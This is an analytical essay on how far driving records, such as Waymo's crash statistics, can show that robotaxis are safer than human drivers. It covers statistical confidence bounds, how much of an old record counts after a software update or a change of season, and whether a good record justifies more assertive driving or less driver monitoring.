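The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared human drivers with Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. They counted only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 of these per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

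To get these figures, the researchers had to guess which robotaxi crashes a human driver would have reported, because companies must tell the federal government about even minor crashes, while human drivers often drive away without reporting them. Of 736 crashes across all companies, they judged 22 per cent reportable, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects to this filtering and questions whether a comparison between so few robotaxi crashes and millions of human ones can be taken seriously.

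Waymo's 64 crashes are enough to show a difference from human drivers, who would have had about 203 over the same distance. The precision of such a comparison depends almost entirely on the smaller count, and chance could plausibly have turned 64 crashes into anything from about 49 to 82. It is more reasonable to question how the researchers filtered the crashes, but they would have to have wrongly discarded about 140 Waymo crashes to close the gap.

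The results also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where it had driven little, it was 4 per cent higher. Waymo's own figures show 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures could be right, since they cover different years and different kinds of crash, but a reader who saw only one would have little idea how much the result depends on which years and crashes are counted.

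Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow streets tend to be milder, so part of the difference in severity may come from where the cars drive. A larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, although Waymo's lidar and radar don't need daylight. Both studies use the average driver as the benchmark. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

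IIHS could study only Waymo because other robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for the others.

### Deaths

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo is close to that distance, at 271.3 million miles, but it reports deaths together with serious injuries. It says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths to be statistically meaningful.

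The three crashes in the combined category allow a rough estimate of the upper limit on Waymo's rate of fatal crashes. The limit would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal and about 2.9 if all were. Neither figure is clearly below the national death rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. That rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, since it includes rural roads, freeways and motorcycles. The count of three could rise, because Waymo needs a police report before it can add a crash to the category.

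A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, because many of the same crashes cause both. Waymo's cars also don't speed and have no driver who might be drunk. Waymo cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These last two points are good reasons to expect fewer deaths, but they don't come from the driving record. Driverless cars might also cause a rare kind of crash that is nearly always fatal, and injury figures would not reveal it until it had killed several people.

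*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) is still right about deaths. But for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates, the evidence is now too strong to say we don't know.

### One total, many releases

In 2016, driving 275 million miles seemed impractical. Waymo's fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could cover that distance in about 16 months, but its software would change during that time.

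Waymo combines the miles from all its releases and gives three reasons. Its fleet has grown so fast that recent miles make up most of the total, splitting the miles by release would make each result less certain, and researchers who study features such as automatic braking often combine several manufacturers' systems. Combining the miles is a sensible way to measure what the whole service has done for road safety, but a poor way to judge whether the current release is safe. Waymo itself leaves that question to its safety case.

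Suppose the fleet grows to 6 million miles a week and a release stays on the road for eight weeks. The fleet will drive 48 million miles on that release. If it causes no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate is 3/48 million, or one per 16 million miles. The national rate is about one per 92 million miles, so eight weeks without a death couldn't rule out that the release is nearly six times as deadly as human drivers.

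The same release could easily be shown to be better than human drivers at avoiding serious injuries, because human drivers would have caused about ten serious-injury crashes over that distance. Showing that it's as good as the software it replaced is much harder. Waymo's past rate is about one serious-injury crash every 90 million miles, and a release three times as dangerous as that would still have a one-in-five chance of finishing its eight weeks without one.

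Minor injuries give an earlier warning. At the past rate, the release would have about 32 injury crashes in eight weeks. If the true rate had doubled, there would be about 64, and the company would notice well before the end. If it had risen by 20 per cent, there would be about 39, but even a release that left the rate unchanged would have at least that many about one time in eight.

Adding 48 million miles at twice the usual injury rate to Waymo's pooled record would lower its advantage over human drivers only from 82 per cent to about 80. A chart of the crash rate over time would show more. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. That suggests its later software has been better on the whole, but a trend over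 many months can also hide one bad release.

### Good averages and rare situations

The same dilution happens within a single release. Suppose a robotaxi has 100 times its usual rate of injury crashes in a situation that makes up one mile in every 10,000, such as driving past a fire engine at night. It would be about 18 times as dangerous in that situation as an average human driver is overall, yet its total injury crash rate would rise by only 1 per cent. In 271 million miles, those miles would account for about two of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and nobody looking at the total would have reason to examine them separately.

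A clean record in that situation wouldn't prove much either. The fleet would have driven only about 27,000 miles in it, so the 3/n limit would be one crash every 9,000 miles. For each hazard, n has to be the distance the fleet has driven with that hazard present, and a company can know this only if it logs the conditions as well as the miles.

Waymo's results vary a good deal by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 its benchmark predicts. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, which is a much smaller improvement. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of its injury crashes. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so the totals alone can't show whether other drivers are failing to stop behind its cars or its cars are braking in ways that people don't expect.

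The largest gap in the evidence is freeway driving, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison with human drivers because it has driven too few freeway miles. Miles on surface streets are a weak substitute. A car has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as at 25 mph. A robotaxi that can't interpret a situation can often stop on a city street without much danger, but stopping in a freeway lane may be the most dangerous thing it could do. Human drivers also crash less per mile on freeways, so the benchmark is stricter and a fleet needs more miles to show that it has met it. Before California barred Waymo from freeways, the company had paused its freeway service once over safety concerns at construction sites. Little in its record on city streets had pointed to these problems.

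### Starting with a small fleet

The 3/n limit leaves out everything engineers knew before the first mile. Zhao and colleagues include that knowledge with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states a belief that the evidence can support, and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with both that belief and the driving record.

For example, suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident, from tests and design reviews, that a car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than the human rate. The assessor doesn't say how unsafe the car might be if this is wrong, so the method assumes the case that is hardest to detect, a car only just worse than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues' formula then requires 69 million miles without a death for 95 per cent confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance,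 and here "95 per cent" is how strongly the assessor should believe the claim. But the miles raised that confidence only from 90 to 95 per cent. Most of the confidence came from the tests and reviews, and if the assessor trusted those too much, the result is wrong too.

Even 69 million miles is a long way to drive before launch. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini therefore ask only how likely the system is to get through its next limited period of operation without an accident. In their approach, which they call "confidence bootstrapping", the company keeps early operation small, and each safe period supports a larger one.

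A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a car will practically never cause a fatal crash, and assumes nothing about the other 10 per cent. Before the car has driven at all, the assessor can promise only a 90 per cent chance of a safe first stretch, because the car might be terrible. After a million safe miles, a terrible car would almost certainly have killed someone already, and a car with a very slight flaw will probably get through the next stretch as well. The worst possibility lies between the two, and working it out gives these minimum chances:

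| Next stretch, after 1 million safe miles | Minimum chance of no fatal crash |
|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 99.6% |
| 1 million miles | 97.4% |
| 10 million miles | 92.7% |

The record therefore supports driving about the same distance again much better than it supports driving ten times as far. If a company's fleet doubles its mileage every month, it drives about as far each month as in all the previous months together, so the minimum for the coming month stays near 97 per cent however long the record becomes. If the fleet stays the same size, the minimum keeps rising.

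The method is also fragile, because one fatal crash that the car caused would refute the belief that it practically never causes them. In the simplified version, nothing else supports the prediction, so the guaranteed confidence would fall to zero. An assessor who wants to keep some confidence after a crash needs evidence about how often a good system would have one.

Bootstrapping also does not make the first miles safer. A small fleet limits how many people an unsafe car can hurt, but each person who encounters that car is in as much danger as they would be with a large fleet. Their protection depends on how well the company tested the car before launch. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same between stages, so after an update the company needs a separate argument for counting the earlier miles.

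### When the log leaves out detail

A company whose system fails needs to know what kind of failure it was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow a car's planned manoeuvre or intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm, which might make the car brake unnecessarily, or by missing a real danger. Some logs record which kind of failure occurred, and others record only that the monitor failed.

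They again used conservative Bayesian inference to ask how confident a cautious assessor could be in each case. The assessor began 90 per cent confident that the monitor met a very demanding target, and needed 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate was below a set limit. As long as the monitor made no mistakes, the assessor needed the same number of correct decisions with the less detailed log as with the more detailed one.

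In one example, the monitor failed once after about 900 billion correct decisions. The assessor with the detailed log then needed about ten trillion more correct decisions to become 95 per cent confident again, roughly 1,000 times as many as the assessor with the coarse log. Under weaker starting assumptions, no number of further correct decisions was enough for the assessor with the detailed log, who knew what kind of failure it was.

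The person with less information ends up more confident, which seems odd. A sceptic might think a good monitor would sometimes raise false alarms but would practically never miss a danger. If the log then shows a miss, the sceptic has strong reason to think this monitor isn't a good one. If it shows only "one failure", the coarse calculation counts the event as ordinary bad luck. Its result is the most cautious one for the data it receives, but it can't account for the difference between a false alarm and a miss when the data leave that out.

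The sceptic's belief is extreme, and evidence can rule it out. If similar monitors, including good ones, all miss a danger now and then, one miss is weaker evidence that a monitor is bad. That is why a finite number of further successes was enough with the detailed log in the first comparison. When the kind of failure is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possibility and using the lowest confidence. They use illustrative targets and don't convert decisions into miles, so the 1,000-fold gap isn't an estimate for any real robotaxi.

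They also tested the assumption that each decision is independent of the one before. This is often false in real driving, since a car that has an easy minute on a dry, empty street will probably have another. When they allowed for some doubt about independence, the assessor's confidence rose at first as the clean record grew, then began to fall, because a very long run without failures was better evidence of easy conditions than of a good monitor. They warn that even the more careful calculations apply only until the next significant change to the software or to where the car drives.

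## How much of the record counts for a changed system

Suppose a robotaxi company has driven 100 million miles on Release 8 without a death and is about to install Release 9. It should count only some of those miles in favour of the new release, although counting all or none of them would be easy.

If the entire failure-free record of earlier releases counts toward Release 9 of a self-driving car's software, Release 9 has a perfect record whether the engineers retrained the model that detects pedestrians or corrected a spelling mistake on the passenger screen. The 3/n limit, an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, also holds only for a car that doesn't change.

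Counting none of the earlier miles means starting again after every update, and few releases would last long enough to drive 275 million miles. It also wastes information. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, accept that a small change can drastically reduce reliability, but point out that this is rare. If the engineers changed one function after 100 million safe miles, most people would rightly prefer riding in Release 9 to riding in a car with no history.

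### Proven in use

Industrial standards tend to count a safety record only if nothing has changed. IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, lets engineers argue that a component is "proven in use" because it has served long enough without relevant failures. According to Salako and colleagues, the standard admits this experience only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions of use. Ten years of good service from a valve controller would therefore stop counting if the supplier edited its software or the plant moved it to a different process.

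The more rarely a component may fail, the longer the service record engineers need. By the 3/n rule, it takes 300 million hours without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a component fails less than once in 100 million hours. Ten thousand identical units running day and night would take almost three and a half years to accumulate those hours, and the supplier could not change the software during that time. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

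ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, also allows proven-in-use arguments for existing components. Salako and Muhammad list these arguments among its supporting requirements, together with the management of changes and configurations. A company needs that management to rely on a component's record, because it must show that the component is still the same one. A brake controller that stays the same for years might qualify, but driving software that changes with every release would have almost no usable history under a rule as strict as IEC 61508's.

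Railways instead apply the principle "globally at least equivalent", which requires a changed system to be at least as safe as the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) give French railway law as an example in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, and mention the similar American test of "substantial equivalence" for medical devices.

Engineers who count a system's old safety record after a change are claiming that the changed system is no less safe than the old one, and they can seldom be certain of this. If they are, say, 90 per cent sure, they still need to work out how much of the old record to count.

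### Doubt about the change sets a limit

Suppose Release 8 practically never has a serious crash, and the engineers are 90 per cent sure that Release 9 is no worse. Suppose also that if they are wrong, Release 9 will have a serious crash every million miles. The 10 per cent chance that they are wrong makes its expected rate at least one serious crash per ten million miles. Another billion miles on Release 8 wouldn't lower this figure, because they would provide no evidence about whether the update introduced a fault.

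This is also why counting a fixed fraction of the old miles doesn't work. A company that counted one mile in ten could drive 3 billion miles on the old release and credit the new one with 300 million, however doubtful the update was.

Miles driven on the new release reduce the doubt about it, which miles on the old release cannot do. If Release 9 drives a million miles without a serious crash, the chance that it is the bad version falls from 10 per cent to about 4, and the expected rate of serious crashes falls to one per 25 million miles. After three million such miles, the chance is about 0.5 per cent and the expected rate is one per 180 million.

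Littlewood and colleagues derived this limit for systems such as reactor shutdown software, which engineers judge by how often it fails when called on to act. They make no assumption about how often a worse replacement would fail, so in the worst case it fails every time. If the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse, the new system's expected failure rate could be as high as 1 − 0.9 × 0.999, or about 10 per cent.

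If there is also a little doubt about the old system's failure rate, the figure is 11 per cent. Ten successful tests of the new system then cut it to 0.5 per cent, and 1,000 tests cut it to just over 0.1 per cent, because a system that nearly always fails can't pass many tests. Further tests can't bring it below 0.1 per cent, or one failure in 1,000, because the assessor has said only that the new system is no worse than the old one, and it might be exactly as unreliable.

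The assessor can get past this floor if they have reason to think that the old system might have no faults. If the chance of that is 50 per cent, 10,000 successful tests of the new system reduce the worst-case figure to about one failure in 27,000 demands. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, combine the same kind of belief with the record from before a change. The belief that a system might have no faults is plausible for a simple shutdown system, but not for software that drives a vehicle through a city.

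Littlewood and colleagues also warn that an assessor can be too optimistic if they apply their beliefs about the old system unchanged to the new one, even when they are certain that the new one is no worse. In one example, the assessor expects the old system to fail about once in 1,000 demands, but is unsure of the exact rate. After 100,000 successful tests of the new system, this shortcut gives an expected rate of one failure per 112,000 demands, while the worst case is one per 38,000. The tests would almost certainly have exposed a new system that fails once in 1,000 demands. But if the old system failed that often, the new one could be much better and still fail once in 30,000 demands, which the tests would be more likely to miss.

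### The least favourable case

For cars, an assessor usually asks how confident they can be that the new version is at least as safe as a human driver. The old version has an unknown death rate x, and the new version has an unknown death rate y. Safe miles driven by the old version are evidence about the new one only if x and y are related, so the assessor has to consider pairs of values for x and y.

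In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible pair (x, y). After m safe miles on the old version and n on the new one, the assessor multiplies each pair's probability by (1 − x)ᵐ(1 − y)ⁿ, the chance that such a pair would produce two clean records. The assessor then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

Nobody can justify a probability for every pair. Zhao and colleagues therefore extended conservative Bayesian inference from one version of a car to two. The assessor states two main beliefs, for example:

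- They are 90 per cent sure that the old version is at least 100 times safer than a human driver.
- They are 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse than the old one.

A huge number of priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the new version, which turns out to contain only three pairs:

| Possibility | Before any driving | After 69 million safe miles on the old version | After another 19 million on the new one |
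|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions are 100 times safer than a human driver | 89% | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| Both versions are only just worse than a human driver | 10% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| The old version is nearly perfect and the new one is only just worse than a human driver | 1% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

A prior limited to these possibilities gives the least confidence of any prior that fits the assessor's beliefs, so the assessor can use it without believing that they are the only possibilities.

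The miles on the old version halve the chance that both versions are unsafe. They do nothing to rule out a superb old version that the update ruined, and only miles on the new version make that less likely. The distance needed for 95 per cent confidence therefore depends heavily on how sure the assessor is about the change:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed, after 69 million safe miles on the old version |
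|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 90% | 117 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The figure for 90 per cent is calculated from Zhao and colleagues' formula, and the other figures are ones they reported. Only an assessor who is certain about the change can count every mile driven before it.

A car with no predecessor needed only 69 million miles because the assessor started out 90 per cent confident in the car itself, after tests and design reviews. In the last two cases, the assessor knows only how the new version probably compares with the old one. Good tests of the new version can be worth more than a long record and a vague belief that the update was an improvement.

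Salako and colleagues let the assessor use both kinds of belief. In their example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident in each version and 95 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. With their slightly rounded targets, a car without a predecessor needs 75.5 million miles. By their formula, a clean record of 460 million miles on the old version would reduce this to about 17 million. But if the assessor is less sure about the change than about each version, the exact level of confidence in the change does not affect the result.

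### When a longer record lowers confidence

In that example, 460 million miles is the most helpful length for the old record. Beyond that, more safe miles on the old version reduce confidence in the new one. The same thing happens in Zhao and colleagues' formula. Here the assessor is 99 per cent sure about the change and has no miles on the new version:

| Miles on the old version without a death | Guaranteed confidence in the new version |
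|---|---|
| 69 million | 94% |
| 1 billion | 99% |
| 10 billion | 97% |
| 50 billion | 28% |

Even a car 100 times safer than a human driver would probably have killed someone in 50 billion miles. If the record shows that distance without a death, the assessor has to conclude that the old version is nearly perfect, and under the least favourable prior, a nearly perfect old version always has an unsafe successor.

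An assessor who is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse than the old one still has 1 per cent of doubt, and all of it could apply to cases in which the old version was exceptionally good. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience gives no support for such a belief, but the assessor never ruled it out. It is also somewhat plausible, since an exceptionally good version is harder to match.

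*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) solves the problem with a stronger belief, which it calls "unconditional improvement". The assessor must be equally confident in the change however good or bad the old version proves. A longer record on the old version then always helps, but only up to a limit. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident in the change and has no miles on the new version, the guaranteed confidence approaches 90 per cent but never exceeds it.

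If the old version has an endless clean record and the new one has driven n safe miles, the guaranteed confidence is about c / (c + (1 − c)e^(−rn)), where c is the confidence in the change and r is the human death rate. For c = 0.9, the new version needs 69 million safe miles to reach 95 per cent, the same as the car with no predecessor. Even an infinitely long record on the old version gives the assessor only the 90 per cent confidence that good tests and reviews might have provided without it.

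The old record adds something only if the assessor is surer that the update did no harm than they already were that the new version is safe. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues think this is often reasonable when engineers add an independent safety monitor. If the monitor can only step in and make the system safe, the new system will handle badly only situations that the old one also handled badly. The new system therefore can't be worse, however good the old one was, unless the engineers made a mistake in the design or the analysis.

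This argument is strong for a reactor, where the monitor can only shut the reactor down. It is weaker for a car, because a monitor that brakes for no reason in front of a lorry can cause a crash that the car would have avoided without it.

### From winter to summer

A record can also lose value when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) imagine a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter. An assessor wants to know how much of that record counts for spring and summer, with the same car and road network.

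Driving is counted in scenarios (short sequences of events in traffic) instead of miles. The assessor wants to be confident that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. Before looking at the records, the assessor is 80 per cent sure, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000, and 90 per cent sure that it is at least as safe in summer as in winter.

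Suppose the car has completed 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a guaranteed confidence of 0.844 if the assessor has no winter record, and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so a summer scenario is worth roughly eight winter ones. Each further winter scenario adds less confidence, because the assessor's doubt about the change of season remains.

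The exact figures call for some caution, because the formula Salako and colleagues published in 2021 gives a smaller rise from the same inputs, from about 0.83 to 0.85. Both calculations show a modest gain from a winter record five times as long as the summer one.

The 90 per cent figure is harder to defend than the arithmetic. The reason given is that adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14 per cent of winter driving but 9 per cent of summer driving. If the car fails at a rate h in adverse scenarios and e in ordinary ones, its overall failure rate is 0.14h + 0.86e in winter and 0.09h + 0.91e in summer, so the winter rate is higher by 0.05(h − e).

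Summer is therefore safer if the adverse scenarios are harder for this car. The gap between 14 and 9 per cent affects how much safer it is, but a bigger gap wouldn't make it more certain that summer is safer. The assessor's confidence should depend on whether they have correctly identified which scenarios are harder for the car, and on whether h and e stay the same all year. Either could change with the season. For example, if more children play in the street in summer, an "ordinary" scenario could be more dangerous then than in winter.

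Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for future work. Updates are an even harder case, because a single update can change how the car behaves in every kind of scenario.

### Where the 90 per cent comes from

Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on a no-worse-than belief. They thought doing so might be feasible, and suggested starting with how often similar changes had made things worse.

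For ordinary bug fixes, they argue that programmers succeed more often than they do harm, so 50 per cent would be a cautious value for c. But at that value the old record would count for almost nothing. Even if it were endless and clean, the formula would require about 270 million new miles for 95 per cent confidence, nearly the same as the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a car with no history.

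A company could try to do better by looking at its own past releases. By the 3/n rule, about 30 comparable releases in a row, each no worse than the one before, would support a claim that the next release has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no worse. A claim of 99 per cent would need about 300. If each release stays on the road for eight weeks, 30 releases would take nearly five years and 300 would take 46 years.

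The company would also have to know that none of those releases was worse. Eight weeks of driving is often too little to reveal a modest rise in injury crashes, so a clean list of past releases may include several that were slightly worse. A release that retrains the main driving model also isn't comparable with 30 that adjusted the route planner.

A falling crash rate can hide a bad release. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the latest update is bad, a forecast that extends the trend will keep predicting improvement until the next failure comes surprisingly early. They say that no one has yet found a sound argument that every update makes a car more reliable, and that such an argument may be impossible.

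Doubt also builds up from one release to the next. If the engineers are 90 per cent sure that each update is harmless, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten updates were harmless is only 35 per cent. Release 18 might still be as safe as Release 8, because a later update can repair the damage from an earlier one, but the engineers would have to compare the two releases directly to find out.

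The formulas for two versions also assume that neither version has failed, so they can't be applied directly to Waymo's record, which includes three serious-injury crashes. Salako and colleagues explain that after a software failure in a critical system, engineers usually fix the fault and assess the system again from scratch. Even the new assessment can be too optimistic if they keep their original beliefs, because the fault may show that their reasons for trusting the design were wrong.

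For a retrained neural network, I don't think any of this supports a figure as high as 90 per cent. An engineer who fixes a bug can name the fault they removed, and one who adds a monitor can explain why the new system should fail in fewer situations. Someone who retrains a network can do neither. Repeating earlier tests on the new version can give some evidence, but only about the situations those tests cover.

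Littlewood and colleagues suggest that the method is still useful in reverse, for working out what someone would have to believe to justify an optimistic claim. Suppose a company releases a retrained model without any new driving and says it is 95 per cent confident in the model's safety because of the old record. Under unconditional improvement, the company must be at least 95 per cent sure that retraining did no harm. An assessor can then ask what supports that number, which is a more specific question than whether the old record was good.

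Companies can also try to depend less on the claim. Zhao and colleagues recommend pairing the machine-learning software with a simpler safety system that engineers can check by conventional methods. If the company leaves that system alone when it retrains the network, the tests that showed it was built correctly still count. Its service record is less certain to count, because a retrained network makes different mistakes. A safety system that has compensated for 1,000 late detections of pedestrians may never have dealt with a network that misjudges the speed of lorries.

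## How a good record is used to justify bolder behaviour and less supervision

A company that can't show that a change is harmless can still argue that its good record leaves it some safety to spare.

### The argument and its weak points

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system is much safer than human drivers.
2. The change (bolder driving, a wider service or less oversight) will use up only part of that margin.
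3. A useful change is acceptable as long as the system stays safer than human drivers.
4. Therefore, the change is acceptable.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is wrong.

Critics of Tesla mostly dispute the claim that its system is much safer than human drivers. They say that the company compares the wrong crashes, or that its record comes from cars with an attentive driver at the wheel.

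The claim that the change will use up only part of the margin is usually the weakest. Suppose a cautious robotaxi always waits behind double-parked lorries, and its developer now wants it to squeeze past them, which it would do once every 100 miles. If one squeeze in 20,000 injures someone, the change adds 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate up to June 2026 was 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, so a fleet with Waymo's record would still be far safer than people. But if the risk is one in 2,000, the change adds five injury crashes per million miles, which is more than the whole margin. No one can tell from the old record, however long, which figure is right, because the old car never squeezed past a lorry.

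Other critics accept the numbers but reject the rule that "safer than human drivers" is good enough. If a change doubled Waymo's injury crash rate, its cars would still have 64 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers. But at 4 million miles a week, the change would cause about 140 more injury crashes a year. Someone hurt in one of them could fairly complain that Waymo had a safer version and stopped using it.

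The company's best reply is that bolder cars allow a bigger service, which replaces more human driving. In this example, the fleet would have to drive about 28 per cent more miles than it otherwise would before total injuries fell, and all of those extra miles would have to replace human driving. Some wouldn't, because robotaxis drive empty between trips and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus.

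Even if total risk falls, it may shift to different people. Passengers get a quicker ride and the company gets more business, while a pedestrian at a crossing gets a smaller gap and no benefit. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen argued in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that safety has to include legal and ethical constraints as well as low risk. On that view, a company can't use better results for everyone else to justify careless driving towards one group.

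### Waymo's cars become "confidently assertive"

Waymo's cars were long known for being extremely polite. SFist (2025) reported in June that the company's engineers had been testing more human-like behaviour, partly so that passengers would arrive sooner. David Margines, a director of product management, argued that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what other people on the road expect. He also said some of the new behaviours had made the cars safer, although SFist had not seen the data.

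By the autumn, people in San Francisco had noticed Waymos driving more boldly, and Bindley (2025) collected their accounts for the Wall Street Journal in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. One driver followed two Waymos that zigzagged between lanes in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes. At a four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Another began to accelerate when a pedestrian had only just cleared its front. Police in nearby San Bruno pulled one over after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them.

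Some passengers preferred the new style. Jennifer Jeffries used to avoid Waymos downtown, and once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now finds they handle the area as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass other cars closely enough to alarm her.

Waymo confirmed that the general change was deliberate, though some of the incidents may have been mistakes, and a handful of stories is not enough to establish how often the cars break rules. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive", and that this had been necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that cars which are too passive disrupt traffic, and gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. The law forbids crossing a double yellow line, but it also forbids obstructing traffic. A human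 driver would go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do so too.

Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular violations. In a radio interview that WUKY (2025) carried, Bindley said that Waymo denied intending to make its cars bend the rules. Passing a stopped truck is a planned behaviour, so engineers can write a claim about it, test it and add it to the safety case. If Waymo's denial is true, the illegal U-turn was a fault, and no argument for assertive driving justifies it.

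The same article mentioned Waymo's record, but not as a reason for the change. A spokeswoman said that the cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver and had 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. A critic connected the record to the change in a Pixel Envy post titled *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers, So It Is Making Its Cars More Human*. The post argues that caution and deference probably explain the good figures, so assertive driving is a step in the wrong direction.

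That worry was reasonable, but Waymo's later figures don't support it, at least for the worst crashes. If the human benchmark was about the same in 2025 as in 2026, a 91 per cent reduction over 100 million miles means about two serious-injury crashes. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million miles and had about three such crashes in total. It drove most of the extra miles after people began to notice its bolder driving. Waymo was also improving other parts of its software in those months, so the bolder driving may have helped, had no effect or done some harm that the other improvements outweighed. A count of serious injuries also excludes lesser effects, such as a pedestrian having to hurry.

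### The danger of too much caution

An overcautious car can cause rear-end crashes or hold up an ambulance, and Waymo's safety case already has a criterion for impeded progress. The company therefore had a safety reason to make its cars less cautious, regardless of its crash record.

The problem also continued after the change. Some of the readers Axios asked about the cars in spring 2026 described Waymos that froze or overreacted to minor obstacles and caused traffic jams (Axios, *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo*, 2026). The same fleet can be too timid in one situation and too pushy in another, so "more assertive" is too broad a description to approve or reject.

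The defence is much stronger for some behaviours than for others. Going round a delivery truck gets traffic moving and is what other drivers expect. Changing lanes without a signal makes a car harder to predict, although Margines said assertiveness was meant to make it more predictable. Accelerating just behind a pedestrian saves perhaps only a second.

If Margines is right that the new behaviours made the cars safer, Waymo doesn't need to reduce its safety margin, and it doesn't need its good record to justify the change. The company could support his claim by publishing how often its cars stopped improperly and how often other vehicles hit them from behind, before and after the change. It would also have to show that crashes in which its own cars struck someone had not increased.

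### Tesla and "the safety statistics"

Tesla has tied its record to weaker supervision much more openly. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The car's warnings to inattentive drivers, which owners call nags, therefore help keep it safe.

In 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the steering-wheel warnings would be "gradually reduced, proportionate to improved safety", according to Teslarati's *Tesla scales back driver monitoring with latest Full Self-Driving release*. He had also agreed with a Twitter user that drivers with more than 10,000 miles on FSD shouldn't get them at all. Bishop (2023), in *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, reported that the idea had drawn the regulator's attention. That proposal relies on the driver's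 record instead of the car's. A driver with 10,000 uneventful miles may know the software's faults well, or may have stopped expecting any.

At the end of 2023, however, Tesla had to tighten the safeguards on Autopilot, its more basic system. It recalled more than two million cars to add warnings and controls, and admitted that the existing ones might not prevent misuse. TimesLIVE's *No Tesla recall planned in Europe over Autopilot concerns* (2023) quotes Ann Carlson, then acting head of NHTSA, who wanted monitoring systems to account for how "humans over-trust technology".

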